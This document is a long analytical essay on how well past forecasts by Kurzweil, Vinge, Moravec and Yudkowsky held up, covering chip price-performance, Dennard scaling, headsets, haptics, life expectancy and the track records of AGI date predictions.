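Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses speed on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits, to compare old and new chips consistently. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, because small rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, but the circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers are far smaller, so designers can fit many more on a chip.

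Since about 2017, chipmakers have put much of their effort into this cruder arithmetic. The RTX 5090 does sixteen times as many calculations per second in 4-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit. (Nvidia advertises twice the 4-bit figure in the table, because it counts calculations that the chip can skip when some of the numbers are zero.) The same card is only three times as fast as the Radeon of 2009 in 64-bit arithmetic and costs more than five times as much. A dollar spent on these cards, adjusted for inflation, bought slightly less 64-bit computing in 2025 than in 2009.

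The low-precision figures are fairer for Kurzweil's purpose. His unit was the neural-connection calculation, in which a chip multiplies an incoming signal by a connection's strength and adds the result to a running total. The neural chips of the 1990s generally did this with 16 bits or fewer, and nobody thinks connections between brain cells are accurate to seven decimal places. However, makers now count the multiplication and the addition as two calculations, so a strict conversion into Kurzweil's unit would halve the modern figures and add a year or two to the delays. The 2019 forecast was not met even on the most favorable of these measures.

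### The double exponential

Kurzweil based his dates on the assumption that computing per dollar would double every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the speed per dollar of graphics chips doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used for machine learning. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, it later estimated a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent range of 1.4 to 2.3. The later estimate multiplies each chip's calculations per second by the number of bits in each calculation, so a chip that does twice as many calculations at half the precision counts as no faster.

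The recent growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. Kurzweil had assumed that it would double every year, so whether his assumption looks right depends on the period measured. Epoch also had to estimate many of the prices. Google and Amazon mostly keep their own chips, so Epoch used what those companies paid their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be on the open market.

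The consumer cards show the same slowdown over a longer period. Between the Radeon of 2009 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about elevenfold, or one doubling roughly every four years. If each 4-bit calculation in 2025 counts as much as a 32-bit one in 2009, the gain is about 175-fold, or one doubling every two years.

None of these measurements supports double-exponential growth. If the doubling time had kept shrinking as it did on Kurzweil's chart, it would now be well below a year. By June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he was calling the price-performance trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is ordinary exponential growth.

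He also gave the first and last values on his trend line, 0.000007 calculations per second per constant dollar in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest data. That is about 54 doublings in some 85 years, or one every nineteen months. In the same interview, he said that the cloud doubles in speed every year for the same money, which is considerably faster than his trend line implies. With the 1999 starting price and brain estimate, a doubling every nineteen months means that $2,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2034.

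Luu thinks the double exponential came from poor curve-fitting. He says Kurzweil plotted a set of points for silicon chips and a much older one from before silicon, then fitted a curve that had to bend upwards to reach them all. Luu was following the semiconductor industry's published roadmaps at the time. He recalls that companies raced to beat the schedule, which briefly made growth look faster than exponential, and that engineers generally knew it couldn't last.

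### Why the doubling slowed

The engineers also expected the end of Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had shown in 1974 that smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls by half, and twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the total heat doesn't change.

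This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because transistors leak current when the voltage gets too low. At a fixed voltage, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so fitting twice as many into the same area of chip produces twice the heat. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds much. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and many processors still run at 3 to 5 gigahertz.

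Kurzweil's one-year doubling relied on transistors becoming both faster and more numerous, but the speed trend ended. Growth in the number of transistors alone gives a doubling every two years, close to what Epoch measured for machine-learning chips. According to Luu, the expected end of Dennard scaling was so widely known that undergraduate classes covered it, so Kurzweil could have learned this by asking a chip designer.

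Chips also need far more power than Kurzweil expected. His 1990 book, as quoted by Luu, claimed that they "use insignificant amounts of electricity". The Radeon of 2009 drew up to 188 watts and the RTX 5090 draws up to 575, while a human brain runs on about 20.

### Buying more chips

The world's total computing power has grown much faster than price-performance because buyers have spent more. Based on Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending grew 16-fold and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about fortyfold. That is a doubling roughly every six months, twice as fast as Kurzweil's rate, but most of the growth came from larger budgets, so it isn't evidence for a law about how much computing a fixed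 sum will buy.

Kurzweil predicted that machines would hold more than 10 per cent of the combined computing power of people and machines by 2019, and more than 99 per cent by 2029. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. The AI chips in Epoch's data, all sold between 2023 and 2025, can perform about 9 × 10^22 per second in 4-bit arithmetic, less than a thousandth of that. Phones and ordinary computers can't make up the difference, because five billion of them would each have to be faster than an RTX 5090 to reach even 10 per cent. Kurzweil's estimate of a billion computers was too low, but he badly overestimated how fast each would be.

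### Nanotubes, stacked chips and disks

Kurzweil also predicted that in 2019 three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be "a prevalent form of computing circuitry". Kurzweil (2007) said in a talk that a nanotube circuit was due on the market the following year and that Intel's engineers were confident about three-dimensional molecular computing. In August 2019 researchers at MIT announced a working processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, whose main achievement was running a simple program that printed a greeting. Commercial processors had billions of silicon transistors by then. The forecast was wrong, and silicon is still the standard material in 2026.

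Kurzweil did better with three-dimensional chips, although they arrived later than he claimed. He marked them "commonly used" in 2009, but cited expectations that memory chips joined by vertical connections would appear in 2012 and processors built that way in 2014. Samsung began mass-producing flash memory with its cells stacked in layers in 2013, and this became the normal design for phones and laptops. Graphics cards with vertically connected memory stacks went on sale in 2015, and AMD sold a desktop processor with extra memory stacked on top in 2022. AI chips now depend on stacked memory. The processors themselves still mostly have a single layer of transistors, so stacking has prolonged the use of silicon, while he expected a new kind of hardware to replace it.

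He predicted the end of rotating disks in two stages. By 2009, personal computers would mostly have no moving parts. He marked this correct because music players and similar devices with flash memory outnumbered those with disks, though he conceded that flash drives still cost more. By 2019, electronic memory would have "fully replaced" rotating disks. It nearly had in new laptops, but manufacturers shipped more than 300 million hard disks that year, and data centres still use them for bulk storage because they cost less per byte. The word "fully" makes the prediction false, although a grader who considered only portable devices could reasonably call it a success.

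One forecast about the use of hardware has held up well. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution. Genetic algorithms remained a minor technique, and 2019 was too early for neural networks, but the chips in Epoch's data are mainly used for neural networks.

### A smaller brain

Kurzweil could also bring the date closer by lowering his estimate of the brain's computing power, though at his projected rate of progress, halving the estimate moves the date by only one year. In Edge's *The Singularity* he was still using the 1999 figure and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he halved the figure to 10^16 calculations per second for a machine that matches the brain's functions, and gave a much higher one for copying a particular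 person's mind. The timeline in Computerwoche has $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2020.

The change in 2024 was far larger. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second" to match what people can do, that he had expected this in 2029, and that progress was on track. A trillion is 1/20,000 of the figure in the 1999 book, and it is the speed that book predicted for an ordinary $1,000 computer in 2009, a forecast he later marked correct. Taken literally, his remark means that people could buy brain-equivalent hardware in 2009, twenty years before the date he gave.

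He may have meant a trillion calculations per second *per dollar*, since he had just been quoting figures per dollar. Going from 135 billion to a trillion takes 2.9 doublings, which would take until about 2029 at Epoch's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years. On this reading, $1,000 would buy 10^15 calculations per second, a twentieth of the 1999 estimate. The arithmetic works, but it differs from the calculation he published in 1999.

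The table gives the year when $1,000 in 1999 dollars buys each amount of computing. The middle column uses Kurzweil's original starting price and one-year doubling time. The last two columns start from the RTX 5090 and use the slower rates given above.

| Estimate of the brain (calculations per second) | Kurzweil's 1999 method | 4-bit arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 (1999 book) | 2021 | 2032 | 2044 |
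| 10^16 (2005 book) | 2020 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 10^15 (2024, if he meant per dollar) | 2017 | by 2025 | 2033 |
| 10^12 (2024, taken literally) | 2007 | by 2009 | by 2009 |

Depending on the estimate and the arithmetic, brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 either arrived by 2009 or is still almost two decades away. A forecaster who can choose both after the fact can defend almost any date. The lower estimates also make the forecast depend more on software, because if a trillion calculations per second is enough, the computers of 2009 lacked only the software.

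## Why did the interface and social forecasts go wrong?

The volunteers' grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions don't clearly support the common view that he predicted hardware well and society badly. The average grade was about 3.8, where 5 means "false". The two best-scoring statements were about social matters, the underclass and privacy, and the five that every grader marked false were about interfaces. Some hardware predictions also plainly failed, such as the one that computers would be made of carbon nanotubes.

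Armstrong published an average score for each of the 105 statements but didn't group them by subject. One reader looked for groups with a principal-component analysis, which searches a set of scores for a few underlying patterns. The strongest pattern explained only 14 per cent of the variation. The reader wasn't sure the analysis was correct, but suspected that the virtual-reality statements might belong together.

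Some of the social predictions were also easy, and in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) Armstrong again told the graders not to mark them down for being easy.

Another reader, who returned to the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020, thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. The reader's examples included speech recognition and translation apps, which nobody could have predicted in 1999 just by extrapolating from the performance of existing language software. This view fits the record better than the common one. But the examples concern what software can do, and Kurzweil was much less accurate about how many people would dictate their writing or learn from software.

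Older forecasts show a similar difference. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Fewer than half of the predictions overall had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change, which is a reason not to dismiss every conservative forecast as easy to get right.

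Computing seems easier to forecast than most other technologies. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. His panel of eight experts accepted fewer than half of them, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communication. In Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), the four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers", and two of the four worst were about human hibernation. Business use is a habit as well as a technology, so these results don't show that forecasters can get only hardware right.

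### Headsets and glasses

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would routinely use three-dimensional displays in glasses and contact lenses to interact with computers and each other. In the 2005 talk quoted by IEEE Spectrum, he expected images to be "written directly to our retina" by 2010.

Virtual-reality equipment was fairly good by the 2019 deadline. That May, Facebook released the Oculus Quest, a $399 headset that tracked the wearer's head and hands without a separate computer or sensors around the room. But it weighed more than half a kilogram and cut the wearer off from other people. It also made some users sick, because they saw movement that their inner ears didn't sense. A phone was easier to use for email, shopping or reading the news.

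The market researcher IDC counted shipments of 11.2 million virtual- and augmented-reality headsets in 2021 and 8.8 million in 2022. Manufacturers shipped about 1.2 billion smartphones in 2022, or nearly 140 for every headset. In a spring 2023 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29 per cent of American teenagers owned a virtual-reality device but only 4 per cent used one daily. Sales and use were low despite heavy investment by Meta, Facebook's parent company, which lost more than $80 billion on its headset and glasses division from 2020 to 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's jobs and closed several of its game studios.

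Display glasses also bothered the people around the wearer. Google began selling Glass, which had a camera and a small display above one eye, to early users in 2013 for $1,500. Some bars banned it because customers didn't want strangers filming them, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. Mojo Vision, which had built a prototype display in a contact lens, suspended the project in January 2023 for lack of funding.

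Smart glasses did eventually sell. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, reported sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025. Most of these have a camera, speakers and a voice assistant, but not the display that Kurzweil had predicted. Leaving it out helps them look like ordinary sunglasses and cost much less than a headset.

### Touch over the whole body

Kurzweil's prediction of convincing touch was further from coming true, because the technology itself didn't work well enough. By 2019 people could buy a vest with a few dozen small motors that vibrated when the player was hit in a game. Disney researchers had tried a similar idea with twelve motors in the back of a chair. Laboratories have built many such gloves, vests and other devices, but companies have brought very few to market.

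A vibration can signal that something has touched the wearer, but it can't stop an arm from passing through a virtual table. That takes force from motors, pumps or brakes attached to the body. Simulating touch also requires many separate signals. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the gloves that the American company HaptX put on sale in 2022 press on each hand at a little over 130 points. They cost about $5,500 a pair and cover only the hands.

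Faster chips do little to solve this, because motors and pumps don't halve in price every year or two. Designers also have yet to work out how to combine sequences of sensations into a whole experience. *Haptics and multisensory interfaces*, by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, describes touch as still mostly an isolated accessory to sound and pictures. The foundation expects the nearer-term uses to be in training, for example in medicine, where a hospital might pay for equipment that few people would buy for their homes.

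### Computers in clothes and jewelry

Kurzweil's prediction about computers in wristwatches was more accurate than his prediction about computers in clothes. In June 2019, ten years after his date, the Pew Research Center found that 21 per cent of American adults regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker, which is enough to call computers in watches "common". Smart rings came later and remain a small market. Oura, the best-known maker, had sold 5.5 million by September 2025.

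Computers in ordinary clothing worked, but they have mostly failed to catch on. In 2017 Google and Levi's released a $350 denim jacket with conductive threads in the cuff that let cyclists change the music by brushing a sleeve. The phone still did the computing, and Google shut down the supporting app in 2023.

Kurzweil correctly expected computers to become small and cheap enough to put in clothes, but that gave people no reason to want them there. Clothes are an awkward place for electronics because people wash them and change them every day. Someone who relied on a computer in a jacket would need one in every jacket, or would have to do without it in summer, whereas they can carry the same phone or wear the same watch with any clothes.

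### Adding a year every year

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to the human life span, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. He later explained that he meant a person's remaining life expectancy. If someone has *L* years left on average, and medical progress adds *g* years to that in each calendar year, then after *n* years the person has

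*L* − *n*(1 − *g*)

years left. With 40 years left and *g* at 0.2, that person has 32 left after a decade. If *g* reaches 1, the person still has 40, and above 1 the number grows. Kurzweil calls this point longevity escape velocity.

Luu checked the starting figure and found it too high. The table compares his rates with Kurzweil's and adds later official US statistics on life expectancy at birth.

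| Group and period | Years added per calendar year |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figure for 2001 | almost 0.5 |
| World, about 2001 | 0.3 |
| United States, about 2001 | 0.2 |
| Longer-lived groups, about 2001 | 0.1 |
| United States, 2001 to 2011 | 0.17 |
| United States, 2011 to 2019 | 0.01 |
| Kurzweil's prediction for 2011 | more than 1 |

Luu also objected to using the world figure because much of that rise came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, which doesn't measure how fast the longest lives are getting longer. He noted that life expectancy plotted since 1950 is roughly a straight line that starts to flatten, and that Kurzweil, who normally liked such plots, didn't use one here.

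Kurzweil's later figures support Luu. In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy had risen from 37 to close to 80 over two hundred years, a gain of about 0.2 years per year. He added that medical progress had been "linear, not exponential" because it depended on accidental discoveries. In 2001 he had called the expanding life span "another one of those exponential trends".

He answered in 2010 that biology had just become an information technology, so the faster gains were about to begin. He was right about the information, since the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to under $1,000 in 2019, faster than the cost of computing. But American life expectancy hardly moved in the 2010s, and drug overdoses were one of the main reasons. Drug discovery had also been getting more expensive. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number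 of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Cheap genetic data helps researchers choose what to test, but they still have to give a drug to people and wait for the results.

Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would be "over one hundred" in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* compares this with an American figure of 78.9. Life expectancy was about 77 in 1999, so reaching 100 would have required it to rise by more than a year annually for two decades.

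Kurzweil has also pushed back his date for escape velocity. Luu found that by 2016 he expected it in 2029, eighteen years later than he had predicted fifteen years earlier. In his 2024 interview with Science Friday, he still spoke of it as a future event.

### Privacy, poverty and growth

Kurzweil's best social prediction for 2019 was probably that people would have strong encryption and little privacy. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on encryption for the messages of about a billion users, so that even the company couldn't read them. Meanwhile, phone companies, websites and advertisers recorded where people went, what they bought and whom they contacted. The two trends are compatible because encryption hides a message's contents, but usually not who sent it or when.

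This forecast relied on cheap storage and processing, which Kurzweil had good reason to expect. People only had to use convenient services, not choose surveillance, and the companies had a commercial reason to keep the records.

The prediction about the underclass scored even better but contained much less information. In the 2009 chapter, Kurzweil had made the bolder claim that the underclass would be "politically neutralized through public assistance and the generally high level of affluence". Affluence was not very widespread in the United States in 2009, when the poverty rate was 14.3 per cent, the highest since 1994.

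The forecast for economic growth was even less accurate. Luu reports that Kurzweil expected the economy to follow a double exponential, like computing, so its growth rate should have risen noticeably rather than stayed constant, as it does in ordinary exponential growth. Instead, the American economy's growth rate after inflation fell by almost half, from about 3.5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1999 to about 2 per cent a year over the next two decades.

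One reason for the difference is that computers are only part of the economy. If a tenth of all spending goes on something whose price halves, people save only 5 per cent of their budget. Other spending goes on things like housing, care and schooling, which still depend largely on land and people's time.

### Five conditions at once

Kurzweil had data on trends in processors, memory and radio. In 2010 he cited Cooper's law, under which the amount of information that a given band of radio spectrum can carry doubles every 30 months. He had no such data on how willing people are to wear computers on their faces. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces how he extended the law of accelerating returns from computer hardware to a supposed direction in the whole universe. A forecaster who believes in a law that general has less reason to ask whether it applies to what people will wear.

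Correct predictions about technology can also lead to a wrong conclusion about how people will use it. *Asking the wrong questions* (Evans, 2017) analyses a forecast about the future of the telephone network. The forecast correctly predicted that people would own home computers, connect them to a network and send data across borders. It then concluded that international telephone traffic would grow and that state telephone monopolies would need rules for sharing the charges. Instead, the Internet replaced the old network and now carries the phone calls. Kurzweil was similarly right that people would carry small wireless computers everywhere, but phones came to do so many jobs that computerized glasses and jackets added little.

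Laws and payment rules can hold back a technology that already works. Kling noted that telemedicine, which Kurzweil had predicted would be widely used by 2009, was only starting to spread in 2017. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, generally paid for remote appointments only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for the call. It relaxed these rules when the pandemic began, and remote visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

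Like the prediction that keyboards would become rare, most interface forecasts needed several things to go right together. For display glasses to become routine by 2019, they needed a small, bright display and a light battery that lasted all day. They also needed an affordable price, bystanders who didn't mind, and enough uses for which they beat a phone. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five was

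0.8⁵ = 0.33

or 33 per cent. To make the whole forecast 80 per cent likely, each condition would have needed a chance of about 96 per cent.

The result depends on the calculation's assumptions, though. If the conditions tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of meeting all five can be as high as 80 per cent. There may also be more than one way to meet each condition. If each has two independent ways, both 80 per cent likely to work, the chance of meeting it is 96 per cent, and the chance of meeting all five is 82 per cent. Kurzweil often ruled out such alternatives by naming the device. For example, live captions on a phone would fulfil a prediction that deaf people will read live captions, but not one that specifies glasses.

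Kurzweil got his forecasts for life expectancy and economic growth wrong because he expected both trends to accelerate. Governments have published figures for both for generations, and those series were longer and more reliable than anything he had for computing, so a lack of data doesn't explain every failed forecast either.

Adoption does not always lag behind the technology. AI companions spread quickly once the software was good enough, because people could use them on phones they already owned. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko cites mobile phones as a technology whose success surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. In the early 1980s McKinsey, advising the telephone company AT&T, forecast about 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, but the actual number was over 100 million. Early mobile phones were heavy and expensive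 and had short battery lives, so a sceptic could have listed five doubtful conditions for them as well.

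## What became of the dates given by Vinge, Moravec, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel?

Vinge and Moravec mostly forecast what other people would build. Moravec's hardware dates have held up well, and Vinge's outer limit of 2030 hasn't arrived yet. Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel were trying to build the machines themselves, so most of their dates were when they hoped to finish. They have missed every one of those targets that has come due.

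*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) classifies promises by people building AI as "plans", or predictions that a particular project will reach its goal if someone carries it out. A missed date therefore shows that a plan was wrong only if the project was carried out. For example, if a builder promises a house by June provided the bank lends the money, and the bank refuses, nobody learns whether June was realistic.

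Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind", progress that comes from work and money, from "insight". They thought people were quite good at predicting grind, and that project managers often estimate a project's length well if they aren't directly involved in it. That is a reason to discount a builder's own date. Insight is much harder to schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

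The paper's best-known result was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI from a database of 257, and reported that the 62 by experts looked just like the 33 by non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert opinion without further reasons. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with her.

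Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who had made them. People working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work as well as people, put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions. The figure was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The samples are small, but they suggest that people working on AGI were about as optimistic as futurists, and that both groups were more optimistic than other AI researchers.

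### Vinge's two statements

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years". He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a more specific range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

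The first statement expired in March 2023, and the second has four years left. Critics can therefore call Vinge wrong by citing the first, while defenders can cite the second to say that it's too early to tell. The second is fairer to use because Vinge wrote it to clarify the first. Its range is easy to misrepresent in a database, however. Armstrong reduced every range to its midpoint, rounded down, which would turn Vinge's into 2017, a date he never gave.

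Vinge didn't say how improbable he meant by "surprised", but we can try some numbers. Suppose he gave a 10 per cent chance to the years before 2005, 10 per cent to those after 2030, and spread the other 80 per cent evenly over the years from 2005 to 2030. If the Singularity hasn't happened by the end of 2026, about 12 percentage points remain for the next four years and 10 for everything later. Someone who held these beliefs in 1993 would then put the chance of a Singularity by 2030 at about 55 per cent, down from 90. The years that have already passed are therefore some evidence against Vinge's prediction, even though its deadline is still ahead.

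Checking Vinge's date also requires a definition of the Singularity. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, large networks, biology, or people working very closely with computers. He believed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counted, the Singularity had happened before he wrote the essay. But he meant a runaway in which superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones on an ever shorter time scale. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis isn't such a runaway, though it makes one by 2030 easier to imagine than it was in 2023.

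In 2003 Vinge annotated the essay, and Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, reprinted it with the notes. He still thought the range was reasonable. But he added what he now considered the strongest argument against a Singularity, that people might never manage to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He put this as a half-joking law: the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years

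software effectiveness = *k* × log₂(2^(*t*/*d*)) = *k* × *t*/*d*

where *k* is a constant. Exponential progress in chips would then give only steady, straight-line progress in what they can do. The law has no data behind it, but it names the step that a hardware trend leaves out.

The notes also made the 2030 deadline harder to check. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Everyone would notice a hard takeoff, but during a soft one people could argue for years about whether the transition had occurred.

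Vinge wrote in 1993 that in a world without a Singularity, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work. Clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but the cause was heat, and chips kept improving in other ways. The stall is therefore little evidence for or against his main forecast.

### Moravec and the retina

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that hardware fast enough for a humanlike machine would exist by 2010, though he is sometimes said to have predicted the machine itself. He thought a humanlike computer would need to do 10 trillion calculations per second. If the trend in computing power continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He seems to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty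 years, or by about 2038.

Moravec had also given earlier dates, which were closer to plans. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he estimated the brain's power at about a trillion operations per second. He thought engineers could reach it in ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers for a few billion dollars, if someone paid for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would fund this. He then estimated that a supercomputer could reach that power in about twenty years if AI got as much effort as the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that as well, and began asking when ordinary price cuts would make the hardware cheap.

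To work out how much computing a brain needs, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood its job fairly well, and people who worked on robot vision had written programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the steps. The retina looks for edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

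1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Kurzweil's 1999 figure, which counted the connections between neurons, was 200 times higher. The advantage of Moravec's method is that it measures useful work instead of assuming that a computer must copy every connection. Its weakness is that it assumes the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, an extrapolation Moravec himself called risky.

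His estimate of the computing power needed had been ten times lower in *Mind Children* because he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The tenfold increase should have delayed his date by several years, but new data showed computing costs falling faster than before, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to reach the target by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that the required hardware would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s".

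These hardware forecasts did very well. By 2004 Virginia Tech had built a machine from 1,100 Macintosh computers that did over 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $6 million. That beat the 1988 forecast for a supercomputer by about six years. Two $499 graphics cards from 2019 had a combined peak of 18 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so the forecast for a personal computer came true about a decade early. The RTX 5090 of 2025 reaches the later target of 100 trillion for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1999 money. Using graphics cards to test the forecasts is a little generous, since a card's peak speed isn't the same as a general-purpose processor's instructions per second.

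Moravec's predictions about robots were less successful. *Rise of the Robots*, his article from about 1999, says in its subtitle that computers executing 100 trillion instructions per second will start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The text gives 2040 for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities. It also predicts that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people and about as clever as a lizard that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2010, people could buy small disc-shaped robots that vacuumed, but not robots that took out the rubbish.

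In the article, Moravec allowed roughly ten to twenty years between cheap hardware and a humanlike robot. Kurzweil made a similar allowance for software, and Moravec's is just as hard to derive from a price chart. It is too early to judge the dates of 2040 and 2050.

### Yudkowsky's targets

Yudkowsky began as an observer. In 1996, as a teenager, he predicted the Singularity for 2021 in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that machines as capable as people eventually take over the work. The first doubling after that takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

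2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The argument assumes that only thinking time limits progress in computing, and that building factories and testing chips would speed up by the same factor as thinking. He arrived at 2021 by combining the argument with estimates of the brain's processing power and the trend in computing speed. No Singularity occurred that year.

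By 2001 Yudkowsky was working at the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded to build an AI that would bring about the Singularity, and he no longer wanted to be seen as a forecaster. He wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He would have liked that date to be 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

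The words "a reasonable chance" make the institute's target a forecast as well, so it can be wrong. The institute also published an ordinary forecast in 2001, guessing that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding. Yudkowsky explained elsewhere that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside the range.

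He also feared that another technology would arrive first. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would come "no later than 2010", and he thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. He was in a hurry partly because he saw superintelligence as the way to avoid that. Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind.

Yudkowsky later disavowed these writings, telling readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky.

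By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thought many people believed this largely because Yudkowsky said it. He argued that Yudkowsky had a mixed record and tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. His two clearest examples were Yudkowsky's earlier dates for nanotechnology and for the institute's AI.

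Garfinkel's other examples were more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, for instance, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself. Garfinkel thought the huge amounts of data and computing power behind recent AI counted against this. He called his examples cherry-picked and said a fuller review would surely give a better impression.

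Some readers objected strongly. One compared the nanotechnology prediction to an embarrassing school essay, because Yudkowsky was barely twenty when he made it. The same reader noted that the institute had called its date for AI "only a guess", and didn't think it had been crazy in 2000 to expect AGI by 2020. Another reader argued that someone who does original work will always have a mixed record, and that people with better records have often just made fewer big claims.

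Others took Garfinkel's side. One pointed out that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's track record. Garfinkel replied that few students go on to found an organisation and spend years working on the beliefs in a school essay. He also thought the current fear of AI closely resembled the old fear of nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky had already discussed his 1999 dates in a 2021 essay against basing AI timelines on the brain. He accepted that they were wrong, but said almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts then. One of Garfinkel's readers answered that Hanson had been writing about bets on scientific theories since 1990. Vinge in 1993 and Yudkowsky himself in 2001 had also roughly expressed their uncertainty by giving ranges of dates.

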